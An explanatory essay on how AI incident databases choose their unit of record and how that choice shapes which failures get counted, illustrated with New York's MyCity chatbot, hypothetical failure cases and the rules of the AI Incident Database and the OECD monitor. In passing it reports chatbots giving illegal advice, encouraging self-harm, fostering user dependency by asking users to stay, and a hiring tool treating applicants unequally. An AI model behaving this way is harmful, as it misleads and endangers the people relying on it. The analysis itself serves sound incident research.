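# How the Unit of Record in AI Incident Databases Shapes Which Failures Get Noticed

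## What an AI incident record is and what it can count

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) pooled the entries of three public databases and counted more than 9,000 incidents collected since 2016. People who work on AI safety and policy use these collections to learn what goes wrong and whether it is happening more often. Their findings depend partly on the unit of record, which is what one entry in a collection stands for. An entry might stand for one question to a chatbot, one person, one product, or one event reported in a newspaper.

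New York City's MyCity chatbot shows how much this matters. The city launched it in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. Reporters from the newsrooms The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024 and found that businesses following its answers would break the law. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the chatbot's answers allowed employers to take a cut of their workers' tips and shops to refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. Its answers also suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. The city took the chatbot down in February 2026.

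The number of incidents in this case depends on what is counted. The AI Incident Database has a single record, *Incident 714*, based on two news articles. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor that also has an entry for the case, *NYC MyCity Chatbot Gives Dangerous, Illegal Advice to Businesses* (2024). Counting wrong answers would probably give a much larger number, since the chatbot stayed online for more than two years. Counting the people who lost money or a home because of a wrong answer might give hundreds or none; the reporters could not measure this with their tests. All of these counts are legitimate, but the unit chosen affects how easy it is to see particular failures.

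### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example from MyCity |
|---|---|---|
| Request | One input to an AI system together with the system's response | A question about housing vouchers and the chatbot's answer |
| Session | A linked series of requests, such as one conversation or one run of an agent | A shop owner's conversation about tips and then about cash |
| User | The person or account that operates the system | The shop owner |
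| Deployment | One AI system that one organisation puts to use for one purpose | The chatbot as the city ran it for business owners |
| Affected person | Anyone the system harms, whether or not they used it | A tenant whose landlord refuses a voucher on the chatbot's advice |
| Event | Something that happened, in a setting and at a time that a source can identify | That landlord's refusal, or the whole run of bad advice |
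| Report | A source document, such as a news article or court filing, that describes an event | The Markup's first article |
| Incident record | A database's single entry for an event, which may rest on several reports | Incident 714 |

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines a report as evidence and an incident record as the editors' own short account of the event behind it. Two reports of a faulty chatbot may therefore concern one incident, although in ordinary speech the phrase suggests two.

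The word "event" in the table is imprecise. Atherton and McGregor accept "a specific event or traceable episode", and the OECD's formal definition covers an event, a circumstance or a series of events. Under either wording, an editor could record two years of bad advice as one event, or record only the advice given to one landlord on one afternoon. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists among the field's unsolved problems whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many people or deployments.

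### How the operational units nest, and where they stop nesting

In the simple case, four of these units nest. Requests make up a session, a user has one or more sessions, and a deployment has many users. If the units always nested this way, a company could log every request and group the requests into any larger unit later.

Accounts are an unreliable way to count people. Three employees may share one login and appear in the log as one heavy user, and one person may hold two accounts. Some systems don't record identities at all. At a council hearing transcribed in citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024), Matthew Fraser, New York City's chief technology officer, said the city recorded the questions people asked the MyCity chatbot, the accuracy of the answers and the number of people served, but nothing that identified anyone. This protects privacy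 but makes it hard to tell whether a shop owner who got a wrong answer in March got a worse one in April.

The boundaries of a session can also be unclear. An agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, may begin a job in one session and finish it in another using notes it saved. If it received a mistaken instruction on Monday and took the harmful step on Thursday, a reviewer who opens only Thursday's session will find the damage but not its cause. The work may also pass through systems belonging to different organisations. Sidhu and colleagues point out that signs of an incident can be spread among cloud providers, partner companies and application developers, none of which can see all the signs.

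Even a deployment can change while keeping the same name. Fraser said in another part of the hearing that the city replaced the model behind the chatbot in the summer of 2024, moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (citymeetings.nyc, *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot*, 2024). In March 2025 the city expanded the chatbot from business questions to city services in general, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). A count of faulty deployments therefore depends on a judgement about whether New York ran one deployment or three.

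Affected people fall outside this hierarchy. The tenant with the voucher may never have opened the chatbot, in which case the city's logs have no row for her. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research that the people harmed by AI incidents are often third parties, groups or society at large. The number of bad requests also doesn't show how many people were harmed. One wrong answer about tips could cost a dozen waiters money, while the many wrong answers to the reporters' test questions harmed nobody.

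### Four choices behind every count

Disputes about how many AI incidents there are tend to confuse four choices: what triggers a record, what one record represents, which records a database's maintainers merge, and what they divide the count by. Maintainers can change any one of these without changing the others.

The trigger is whatever must happen before anyone makes a record. Any request can trigger an entry in a server log, while a law may require a report only after a death. In *AI Incident Collection*, Frase and Dixon suggest that triggers could depend on severity, the number of people affected, the sector or the system's autonomy, and they cite banking as a warning. A 1970 US law led banks to report any transaction of more than $10,000, and criminals found ways to move money without triggering a report. For example, a person can deposit $108,000 over twelve days in daily amounts of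 $9,000 without exceeding a threshold for single transactions. Congress later added a looser requirement to report suspicious activity. Frase and Dixon write that these reports produce messier data but are much better for catching new kinds of crime.

AI collections differ most in the triggers they use when nobody has yet been harmed. A near miss is an event that could readily have caused harm but did not. Atherton and McGregor's example is a bank employee who steps in before the victim of a voice-cloning scam sends the money. An issue, or hazard, is a possible harm that nobody has yet tied to a specific harmful event. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* separates hazards, which are potential dangers, from incidents, which are actual harms. MyCity is a borderline case. Atherton and McGregor would usually class a wrong answer that no one relies on as an issue or a product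 error. According to the machine-written explanation for the OECD monitor's entry, however, harm occurs once users receive wrong information that "could lead to legal or personal consequences". A stricter trigger would have excluded the case until someone identified a tenant who had been harmed.

Records that pass the same trigger can stand for very different amounts of harm, so the unit is a separate issue from the trigger. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, among US users who had sought support. They found two matching records for 2024, each representing one case, and twelve for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases in total. Nearly all of the 2025 cases came from two records,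 one about a company's statement on its users and one about a survey of chatbot personas. The number of records therefore rose sixfold, while the number of cases rose at least five-thousandfold. Neither figure is a good measure of how fast the problem grew, since a single published statement can change the larger one by orders of magnitude.

A merge rule determines when editors combine several reports or events into one record and when they split them. Under Atherton and McGregor's rule, a later lawsuit or regulator's response joins the existing record. The AI Incident Database also groups variants under the first case instead of listing each separately. A variant is a distinct event that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harm. If ten more landlords received the same bad advice, the number of incidents might therefore stay the same.

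Merging duplicates can shrink a count drastically. When Mengesha and colleagues queried the OECD monitor about self-harm, they got 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about chatbots' general tendencies, three individual cases remained. Merging two separate events by mistake is just as easy as missing a duplicate, and it removes a real event from the total. Duplicate reports can also add detail, which a good merge keeps while counting the event only once. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes the US aviation authority's records of collisions with wildlife, where air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of all reports and added detail to another 7 percent that duplicated other sources.

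An analyst gets a rate by dividing a count by exposure, which is the amount of use or the number of people at risk. For example, air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”*. For chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that harmful conversations in the United States rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while conversations in which users sought support rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The number of harmful conversations therefore grew, but their share fell from roughly 60 percent to a third. These figures are rough because they apply OpenAI's published data on ChatGPT to every chatbot, but the number would still rise and the share would still fall even if both levels were somewhat off.

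The four choices also explain how New York's officials could disagree about one chatbot without either side being wrong about the facts. Fraser told the council that his office had checked every time someone asked a question from the press reports and had found very few bad answers beyond those already known. His unit was the request and his trigger was press coverage, so the search could not find wrong answers to other questions. "Very few" also implies a rate, but he gave neither the number of bad answers nor the number of times people had asked. In December 2025, the Comptroller's auditors judged the whole deployment and concluded that the chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information.

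Consistency is a good test of the difference, because inconsistency can only be seen by comparing requests. HackerNoon's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, a reprint of The Markup's first article, recounts that the chatbot once told a reporter, correctly, that landlords had to accept housing vouchers. Ten colleagues then asked the same question, and all ten got the opposite answer. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that when reporters later asked the chatbot one reader's question twice in identical words, both answers differed drastically from the one the reader had received. Aggregate harm also shows in a pattern across many cases and may be invisible in any one of them. For example, if a hiring tool rejects women slightly more often than equally qualified men, each rejection letter looks ordinary.

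### Where the records come from

Three kinds of collection hold most of the evidence on AI incidents. Public databases, which anyone can read, draw on published reports, mostly news. Editors write the records in the AI Incident Database, while the OECD monitor collects and sorts news stories automatically. Mengesha and colleagues caution that such sources favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or diffuse harm.

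Companies' own logs start from requests and sessions. Software screens inputs and outputs in real time, and slower checks review the stored logs later. These tools miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot analyse what a developer does not share.

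Reports required by law go to public authorities. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as a death, to regulators but not to the public. California and, from 2027, New York State impose narrower duties on a few developers of the most advanced models. Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction with mandatory AI-specific reporting as of May 2026. Wei and Heim had already included China, where a 2023 regulation requires companies to report illegal content from generative AI to the government. The two counts seem to differ over whether a piece of illegal content is an incident.

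## How the same failures look when counted by request, session, user or deployment

Suppose 100 organisations each run one chatbot. Each chatbot has 100 users, each user holds 10 sessions, and each session contains 10 requests. That makes 100 deployments, 10,000 users, 100,000 sessions and 1,000,000 requests. The example is simpler than any real log because every person has exactly one account and every request belongs to one session. This isolates the effect of the unit on a count.

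### Scattered and concentrated failures

In Case A, each request has a 0.1 percent chance of failing, independently of all the others, so about 1,000 requests fail. How many sessions, users and deployments have at least one failure? Let p be the chance that a request fails and k the number of requests in the larger unit. One request succeeds with probability 1 − p, and k independent requests all succeed with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

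1 − (1 − p)^k

For a session, k is 10 and the formula gives 1.0 percent. For a user, k is 100 and it gives 9.5 percent, slightly less than 10 because some users have two or more failures. For a deployment, k is 10,000 and it gives 99.995 percent, so almost certainly every deployment has failures. The company behind the chatbots could truthfully say that one request in a thousand fails, even if a critic had correctly reported failures at every customer organisation.

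These figures also depend on counting a user as affected after one failure. If the threshold were two, the number of affected users would drop from about 952 to 46.

In Case B, the same 1,000 failures fall on every request from ten users in one deployment. Failures then affect 0.1 percent of requests, sessions and users, and 1 percent of deployments. Someone who counts only requests can't tell Case B from Case A, although the chatbot is useless to these ten people and only slightly unreliable for everyone in Case A.

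Real conversations probably fall between the two cases. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, ran two detectors for abusive or toxic messages over 777,453 conversations, mostly from a public site for comparing chatbots. At least one detector flagged 4.96 percent of user messages and 6.82 percent of conversations. The average conversation had about 1.9 user messages, so if flags were independent, about 9 percent of conversations would be flagged. Uneven conversation lengths explain part of the gap, and repeated flags within the same conversation probably explain some of it too.

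Concentration also changes what an auditor can find by sampling. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses essentially the same formula in reverse. If 1 percent of responses are harmful, a tester needs 299 prompts to have a more than 95 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful response. If 0.1 percent are harmful, the tester needs about 3,000.

This calculation assumes that the prompts are roughly independent. Suppose an auditor instead reads every request from 30 randomly chosen users, which also comes to 3,000 requests. In Case A, the auditor still has a 95 percent chance of finding a failure. In Case B, the chance is 3 percent, because the auditor has to pick at least one of ten particular users out of 10,000. Drawing 3,000 requests at random from the whole log would bring the chance in Case B back to 95 percent. But the auditor would then see only about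 three failures, and would need the deployment's name on each one to notice that they came from the same deployment.

### Harm without a failed request

In Case C, chatbots gradually make 200 users so dependent on them that they withdraw from friends and family. Each reply is acceptable on its own and each session looks normal, so counting by request or by session finds no failures. Counting by user gives 200 harmed people, or 2 percent, twenty times as many as in Case B. These users could all be in two deployments or spread across every deployment, with two in each.

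Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* that psychological harm often arises from a pattern of replies. One affectionate or flattering reply may be harmless even when repeated or escalating ones are not, and much depends on the user's circumstances.

Sometimes a single conversation supplies enough context. The same chat message can be innocent or part of grooming depending on the messages around it, so *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) groups messages from the gaming platform into 50-line conversations before classifying them. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable chatbot behaviour, includes 229 conversations in which the problem appears only at a later turn. In Case C, though, a reviewer would have to follow the same person across several sessions.

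Recording events instead of requests can still miss slow harms such as dependency. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that these harms rarely produce a discrete event that anyone can report.

Case D involves a different kind of system, which one of the 100 organisations uses to screen job applications. Its 100 users are recruiters, and each of its 10,000 requests is one application. Half the applications come from each of two equally qualified groups. The system refuses 60 percent of one group and 66 percent of the other, so the second group receives 300 more refusals than it would under equal treatment. Nobody can tell which 300 of the group's 3,300 refusals are the extra ones, because each refusal looks reasonable.

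A single recruiter couldn't find the pattern either. With 50 applications from each group, the expected number of refusals is 30 in one and 33 in the other, and chance alone typically shifts that gap of three by about five. Across the whole deployment the gap is 300, and chance typically shifts it by about 48. The people harmed are applicants, who aren't users of the system. Such a pattern may also go unreported, as in Mengesha and colleagues' example of a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes without a journalist ever noticing.

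| Case | Requests | Sessions | Users | Deployments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: scattered failures | 1,000 (0.1%) | 996 (1.0%) | 952 (9.5%) | 100 (100%) |
| B: concentrated failures | 1,000 (0.1%) | 100 (0.1%) | 10 (0.1%) | 1 (1%) |
| C: gradual harm | 0 | 0 | 200 (2%) | 2 to 100 (2–100%) |
| D: unequal treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (1%) |

Only the deployment count is above zero in every case. But it makes Case B look the same as Case D and Case A look by far the worst, even though most of the people affected in Case A received one bad answer in a hundred.

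### What clustering does to the evidence

In Case B, if one of a user's requests fails, all the others fail too. Statisticians call this clustering and measure it with the intraclass correlation, ρ, the share of total variation that lies between clusters rather than within them. ρ is 1 when all observations in the same cluster have the same result, and about 0 when belonging to a cluster makes no difference to the result.

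Clustering makes estimates less certain. The factor by which it increases the variance of an estimate is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. With m observations in each cluster, it is approximately:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of observations divided by the design effect. It tells us how many independent observations would provide the same information. *Including variants on randomized trials* (Higgins, Eldridge and Li, 2024) gives the example of a trial that assigned whole classrooms to a treatment. With 29.8 children per classroom and a ρ of 0.02, the design effect is 1.576, so the 295 treated children provide about as much information as 187 independent ones.

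In Case A, ρ is about 0, so the million requests can be treated as independent. In Case B, if an analyst treats each user as a cluster, m is 100 and ρ is 1. The design effect is then 100, so the million requests carry as much information as 10,000 independent ones, which is the number of users.

Treating each deployment as a cluster reduces the evidence much further. The correlation within clusters, ρ, is only about 0.1, since most requests in the bad deployment still succeed. But each cluster contains m = 10,000 requests, so the design effect is about 990. The data then carry roughly as much information as 1,000 independent requests, and the standard error of the failure rate is about as large as the rate itself. Higgins and colleagues warn that even small correlations can have a substantial effect when clusters are large.

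The count of 1,000 failures is exact regardless, but this matters when someone uses the count to predict next month's failures or to compare two systems. Suppose half the deployments in Case B run an old model and half run a new one. One model will have 1,000 failures in 500,000 requests and the other will have none. A test that treats the requests as independent will put the probability of such a gap arising by chance at practically zero. But all the failures came from one deployment, which had to be running one model or the other, so a lopsided result was certain even if the two models were equally good.

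This is a unit-of-analysis error. Medical statisticians use the term for trials that assign groups to a treatment but analyse individuals, and for trials that treat repeated observations of one person as if they came from different people. *Units of analysis* (Altman and Bland, 1997) cites an arthritis trial that reported a p-value of 0.00000001 from 3,944 observations of only 58 patients. It also cites a review of 196 trials of anti-inflammatory drugs in which 63 percent of the reports used the wrong unit. A critic of another trial pointed out that its one-year death rate was apparently 22 percent when counted by patient but 16 percent when counted by leg.

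AI research has the same problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each item in a benchmark ten times and found that the ten ratings gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. For tests with groups of related questions, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, a social science method that accounts for correlation within each group. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their margins of error for message rates are too narrow, partly because 37.4 percent of the flagged messages exactly repeat earlier ones.

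Incident records can cluster too. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combined three databases without first removing duplicates, so an incident in all three could count three times.

### Inferring one level from another

Analysts can also go wrong by measuring groups and drawing conclusions about the individuals in them, which is called the ecological fallacy. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) gives the classic demonstration, using the 1930 US census. Among individuals, the correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was +0.118, meaning that immigrants were somewhat less literate than other Americans. Across nine regions, however, the correlation between the percentage of residents who were foreign-born and the percentage who were illiterate was −0.619, which could suggest the opposite. The usual explanation is that immigrants had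 settled mainly in regions where most people could read.

Correlations across groups and among individuals can differ greatly in size even when they have the same sign. For race and illiteracy, Robinson found a correlation of 0.946 across regions and 0.203 among individuals.

Zeng and colleagues found a similar reversal in the chatbot conversations they studied. After a chatbot apologised, the user's next message was hostile 3.16 percent of the time, compared with 1.66 percent when it hadn't. Yet the models that apologised more tended to receive less hostility, probably because they had more safety training, frustrated people less and attracted calmer users. A company that looked only at averages for each model might conclude that apologies calm people down, although the individual conversations don't support that.

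Individual data aren't always better, though. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* criticises the belief that associations among individuals are inherently closer to the truth. According to an account from Harvard Medical School, researchers who reanalysed Robinson's data concluded that individual correlations couldn't fully explain individual outcomes either, because people's surroundings also mattered. AI monitoring carries a similar risk. In Case D, a reviewer could check all 6,300 refusals, find every one defensible and wrongly clear the tool.

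### Does the unit steer attention?

The cases support a more general argument:

1. A record shows only what someone can state about its unit.
2. Different failures become identifiable at different levels.
3. People pay attention to what they record and count.
4. The choice of unit therefore steers attention towards some failures and away from others.

Many records have a free-text field, so the claim about what a record can show is too strong. A reviewer who logs one conversation can add that the user seems more dependent every week, but only if the reviewer already knows about the pattern. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* that people often can't tell whether a bad experience was a one-off until someone compares it with the experiences of others. A rejected applicant in Case D has little to write except that the tool rejected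 her. Free text is therefore much less useful for patterns that nobody has noticed.

Analysts can also regroup records, which would make the original unit matter far less. If every row in a request log has linking keys that identify its session, user and deployment, they can calculate all the figures for Cases A and B. If the company deletes these keys, the 1,000 failures could belong to as few as 10 users or as many as 1,000, and analysts can no longer use the log to distinguish the two cases. Zeng and colleagues had conversations but no user identifiers, so they couldn't separate the habits of particular users from the effects of a conversation.

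When keys are missing, the wording of the records can sometimes help link them. Allmendinger and colleagues first matched database entries that shared an identifier or article address, then had a language model judge which of the others described the same incident. They told it to keep records apart when the match was uncertain or when the records described separate incidents of the same kind. This is sensible for counting events, but it does not identify patterns across them.

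Keys aren't enough in Case C, because no request counts as a failure. The log would need to record some weaker signal. Akpinar and colleagues built detectors for eight chatbot behaviours, such as claiming to have emotions or asking the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, and applied them to 705 conversations from a study of delusions linked to chatbots. For seven of the behaviours, the chatbot was 3.6 to 7.3 times more likely than usual to show the behaviour if its previous reply had shown it. Adding up such signals by user could identify people at risk. However, the researchers stress that the signals describe the chatbot's behaviour and don't show that anyone came to harm.

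Case D needs information about the applicants. Dai and colleagues propose comparing a group's share of complaints with its share of everyone who used or applied to a system. Suppose a group makes up 20 percent of applicants and 35 percent of complainants, which is 1.75 times its expected share. The group might complain more readily than others. If its ratio of complaints to harm is at most 1.25 times the average, its risk of harm is still at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4 times the average. The method found groups already known to be at higher risk using only a fraction of the original data on mortgages and vaccine side effects. Each complaint must include the features that define the group, and the analyst must know the make-up of the whole population. The limit of 1.25 is also an assumption that the analyst can't confirm from the complaints.

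Coarse records can't be split without new information because, as Robinson explained, the totals for a group don't determine the numbers inside it. If a record shows only that a deployment with 100 users had 1,000 failures in 10,000 requests, ten users may have had 100 failures each, or all 100 may have had ten each. Similarly, a single record of the MyCity chatbot's bad advice isn't enough to work out how many landlords acted on it. A team can later change the unit it counts by if it starts with fine-grained records and keeps the identifiers that link them to sessions, users and deployments.

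Severity is an exception to the claim that attention follows counts. One death would rightly get more attention than all the minor errors in Case A. Under World Health Organization rules, countries must report even a single case of smallpox. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to the most dangerous AI incidents, such as help with building biological weapons.

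Severity also depends on the unit. Gomez and colleagues applied their proposed criteria to ten incidents, including one in which the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. They estimated that one image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, while the whole pattern would rate 4 or 5. The case met their criteria for an international response only after they had grouped the images together. Even then the rating involved some judgement, because the case didn't meet the scale's numerical description of level 4 in any single category of harm.

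The claim that the unit of counting affects which failures get attention has the weakest support. Gomez and colleagues argue that escalation thresholds determine which harms institutions attend to, but they don't measure this. A direct test would give two teams data on the same million requests, summarised by request for one team and by user for the other, and compare what they chose to investigate. If the argument is right, the team with the request summary should be much less likely to look for the 200 people in Case C.

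## How public AI incident databases decide what is one incident

Outsiders rarely see companies' logs, so the unit in public databases is usually an event described in a news article, court filing or company statement. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists the units of several collections, all of which are versions of this one. The AI Incident Database records incidents linked to public reports. The OECD monitor records incidents and hazards from clusters of news articles. The AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) records incidents and controversies.

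Sharing a unit doesn't make their counts comparable. The collections differ on which events qualify, and on when two reports describe the same event.

### Five questions for a new submission

The AI Incident Database has long written rules for its editors. In the second version of the guide, from October 2026, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to ask five questions about each submission:

1. Is there a specific event? A traceable series of occurrences also qualifies, but a general risk or trend does not.
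2. Can the editor identify an AI system? The source need not name the exact model.
3. Did the system help to cause the harm? Editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened without it.
4. Was there harm or a credible near miss? Ordinary inconvenience is not enough.
5. Is the evidence adequate? At least one source must support the essential facts.

The number of requests or users affected does not determine whether an event qualifies. One unjustified account suspension can qualify, but thousands of complaints that a chatbot is offline do not unless the outage had a serious consequence, such as interrupting emergency care. In Case A of the previous section, 1,000 requests failed across 100 organisations. The database would have no record of this unless somebody documented what one of those failures led to.

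Whether a mistake counts as an incident also depends on where someone catches it. If a chatbot invents a legal citation and a lawyer notices it in a draft, editors would normally treat it as a product error or an issue. If the lawyer misses the error and files the citation in court, it becomes an incident. Similarly, for an event to count as a near miss, something outside the system has to prevent the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power is a near miss, but a robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually isn't. The database therefore holds few examples of safeguards working and can't be used to estimate how often they do.

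### From reports to incidents

Once a submission passes the test, the editor has to decide whether the database already covers the event. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent. One headline reported that 54 workers needed treatment, and another that 24 went to hospital. The database groups both articles under a single incident. It would have two entries if it counted reports, and at least 54 if it counted affected people.

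The databases add later lawsuits and investigations to the original record, which keeps the date of the event or, for a long episode, the date of the first documented harm. A chart of incidents by year therefore puts all of a long episode's harm in the year it began.

Russo and colleagues worked with 3,805 reports on 815 incidents, or about 4.7 reports per incident. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from an MIT tracker of 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents by March 2026, or about four per incident. Counting reports instead of incidents would therefore roughly quadruple the total and give the most weight to the incidents journalists covered most.

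Human editors link reports to incidents by hand. To help them, Russo and colleagues built software that ranks existing incidents by how closely their text resembles a new report. It performed 15 to 25 percentage points better when it compared titles and full descriptions than when it compared titles alone. But the researchers scored it against links that editors had already approved, so the results don't show whether the editors grouped the reports correctly.

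### Events that repeat

Many AI failures are separate events that look almost identical. The database handles these with a category called the variant, which comes from *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022). The paper describes a backlog that included at least nine reports about Israeli security forces using facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors had not accepted these reports as an incident because none of them identified a person whom the system had misidentified.

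The paper then considers the opposite problem of whether each misidentification should be a new incident if all of them became public. It proposes recording the first as an incident and the rest as its variants, since the system, cause, harm and affected population would all be the same. The third variant of incident 50, for example, would be AIID:50.3. Variants don't get their own incident numbers, so a count of incident numbers misses them.

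The 2026 guide still lets editors merge similar events into one incident, but only if they know that both involved the same system. If the system is unnamed in either source, they should normally link the events as related incidents instead. They can also give a repeated event its own full record when merging would hide a distinct actor, location or institutional response. Under these rules, better documentation of a system can lower the incident count. For example, two similar failures of a named chatbot may add only one incident, while two voice-cloning scams with unidentified tools would probably add two.

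One record may cover a single event or many events of the same kind. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Some crashes have their own records, such as a pile-up in a tunnel after a Tesla braked suddenly. Incident 711, however, covers a US regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Investigations often group crashes without giving the details that editors would need to separate them.

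Cases with no clear beginning or end are also hard to divide into incidents. Paeth and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and disinformation campaigns that change as they spread from country to country. For campaigns, Atherton and McGregor now allow two levels of record. A whole operation can be one incident if the source presents it as a bounded effort with the same actors, tools and aims. An event within it can have its own record if it has, for example, a separate victim, date or consequence, but editors are not meant to create a record for every post or image.

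Paeth and colleagues mention records of both types, including several on Russian disinformation and one on a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. The two-level rule makes particular events easier to find, but it also lets records overlap. If an operation has one record and two of its events have their own, a simple count gives three incidents and includes those two events twice.

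### When a pattern is only an issue

Harms that appear only in aggregate are harder to record as incidents. Atherton and McGregor classify a study as an issue if it reports a pattern without identifying particular cases. For claims about discrimination, pricing, ranking or surveillance, editors look for a specific deployment and decisions they can trace. A source that reports only a statistical disparity remains an issue until someone identifies the underlying incidents.

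In Case D from the previous section, a hiring tool refused 300 more applicants from one group than it would have under equal treatment. If rejected applicants sued a named employer, editors could probably record an incident, because they would have a deployment, a group of affected people and a set of decisions. If researchers published the same figures without naming the employer, editors would classify the case as an issue, even though the harm is the same. It would be hard to reclassify it as an incident later, because nobody can say which 300 refusals were the extra ones.

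The database seems to have become stricter about counting societal harms as incidents. In their 2024 paper, Paeth and colleagues wrote that the editors chose to include such harms. Their example was Incident 348, a finding that YouTube recommended more election-fraud content to the users who most doubted the election's legitimacy. They considered it unclear whether the recommendations had harmed any individual viewer. Under the 2026 rules, an editor could reasonably file the same finding as an issue. A future fall in recorded societal harms might therefore come from the rules and not from better systems. However, the guide allows editors to depart from its defaults, so they may not apply the rule so strictly in practice.

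### Why the editors want an event

The editors insist on specifics partly because they can verify them. They can check a dated crash or court filing against a source, and state what remains uncertain without speculating. In a 2022 blog post, McGregor and colleagues gave examples of submissions that did not qualify. An article on the risks that deepfakes pose to online relationships was excluded because it contained no specific example. Research showing that small changes to street signs could fool an algorithm was also excluded, because nobody had yet exploited the weakness.

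Another reason is that a general trend has few details to search for. Before creating a record, editors check for duplicates by searching for the names, places, systems and legal cases in the source. Readers later use the same details to find the record. Atherton and McGregor apply the same standard to events within a campaign, which should get separate records only if editors can document them independently and readers would benefit from finding them separately.

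Editors' workload is also a factor, because people have to investigate and classify each new record. McGregor and colleagues warned that editors would quickly be overwhelmed if they had to process every event by hand. They expected generative AI to make the curve of reported incidents "soon become vertical".

Saving labour is a good reason to merge repeated events, but not to rank a measured disparity below a single event, because a well-designed study takes no longer to record than a car crash. Verifiability is a strong reason to keep forecasts and thought experiments out of the incident count. It is a weaker reason in Case D, where the evidence for the whole pattern is much stronger than the evidence about any one refusal.

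The editors keep such studies as issues, which readers can search alongside incidents. Researchers who download the data may still leave issues out, as Russo and colleagues did because an issue has no past incident to link to. That was sensible for their purpose, but someone studying discrimination would lose much of the relevant evidence by doing the same.

### How the OECD monitor turns news into incidents

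The OECD relies on software for most of these decisions. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process for entries since November 2024:

1. Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into "events". The OECD retrieves those tagged with AI concepts, about 1,000 a day.
2. Two language models read a summary of each event and classify it as an incident, a hazard or unrelated.
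3. The models then classify the individual articles, and the most common label wins. An event that began as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard.
4. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a language model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD monitor's unit is close to what journalists treat as one story. *Event Registry data*, an older OECD note on its news data, defines a news event as a collection of articles covering the same news and calls it a measure of news impact. The articles also influence whether an event counts as actual or potential harm. If most newspapers write about what a faulty product might do next, the monitor could list the event as a hazard even though one article reports an injury.

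The most serious problem for counting is that the software adds articles to an event for only up to four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. Suppose a chatbot contributes to a death, the family sues eight months later and the company settles the following year. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, this would be one incident with several reports, but the OECD monitor could have three entries. The software could still join them through its comparison with existing summaries, but this may fail because an article about a settlement can look very different from one about a death.

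Mengesha and colleagues think the window probably has a real effect on the monitor's counts, because articles about an incident often appear months or years afterwards. Their search for self-harm cases returned lawsuits as well as the harm itself. They did not estimate how many of the monitor's entries are fragments of other entries. The software could also wrongly join separate incidents, such as two crashes of the same car model in one week, if their summaries are similar enough.

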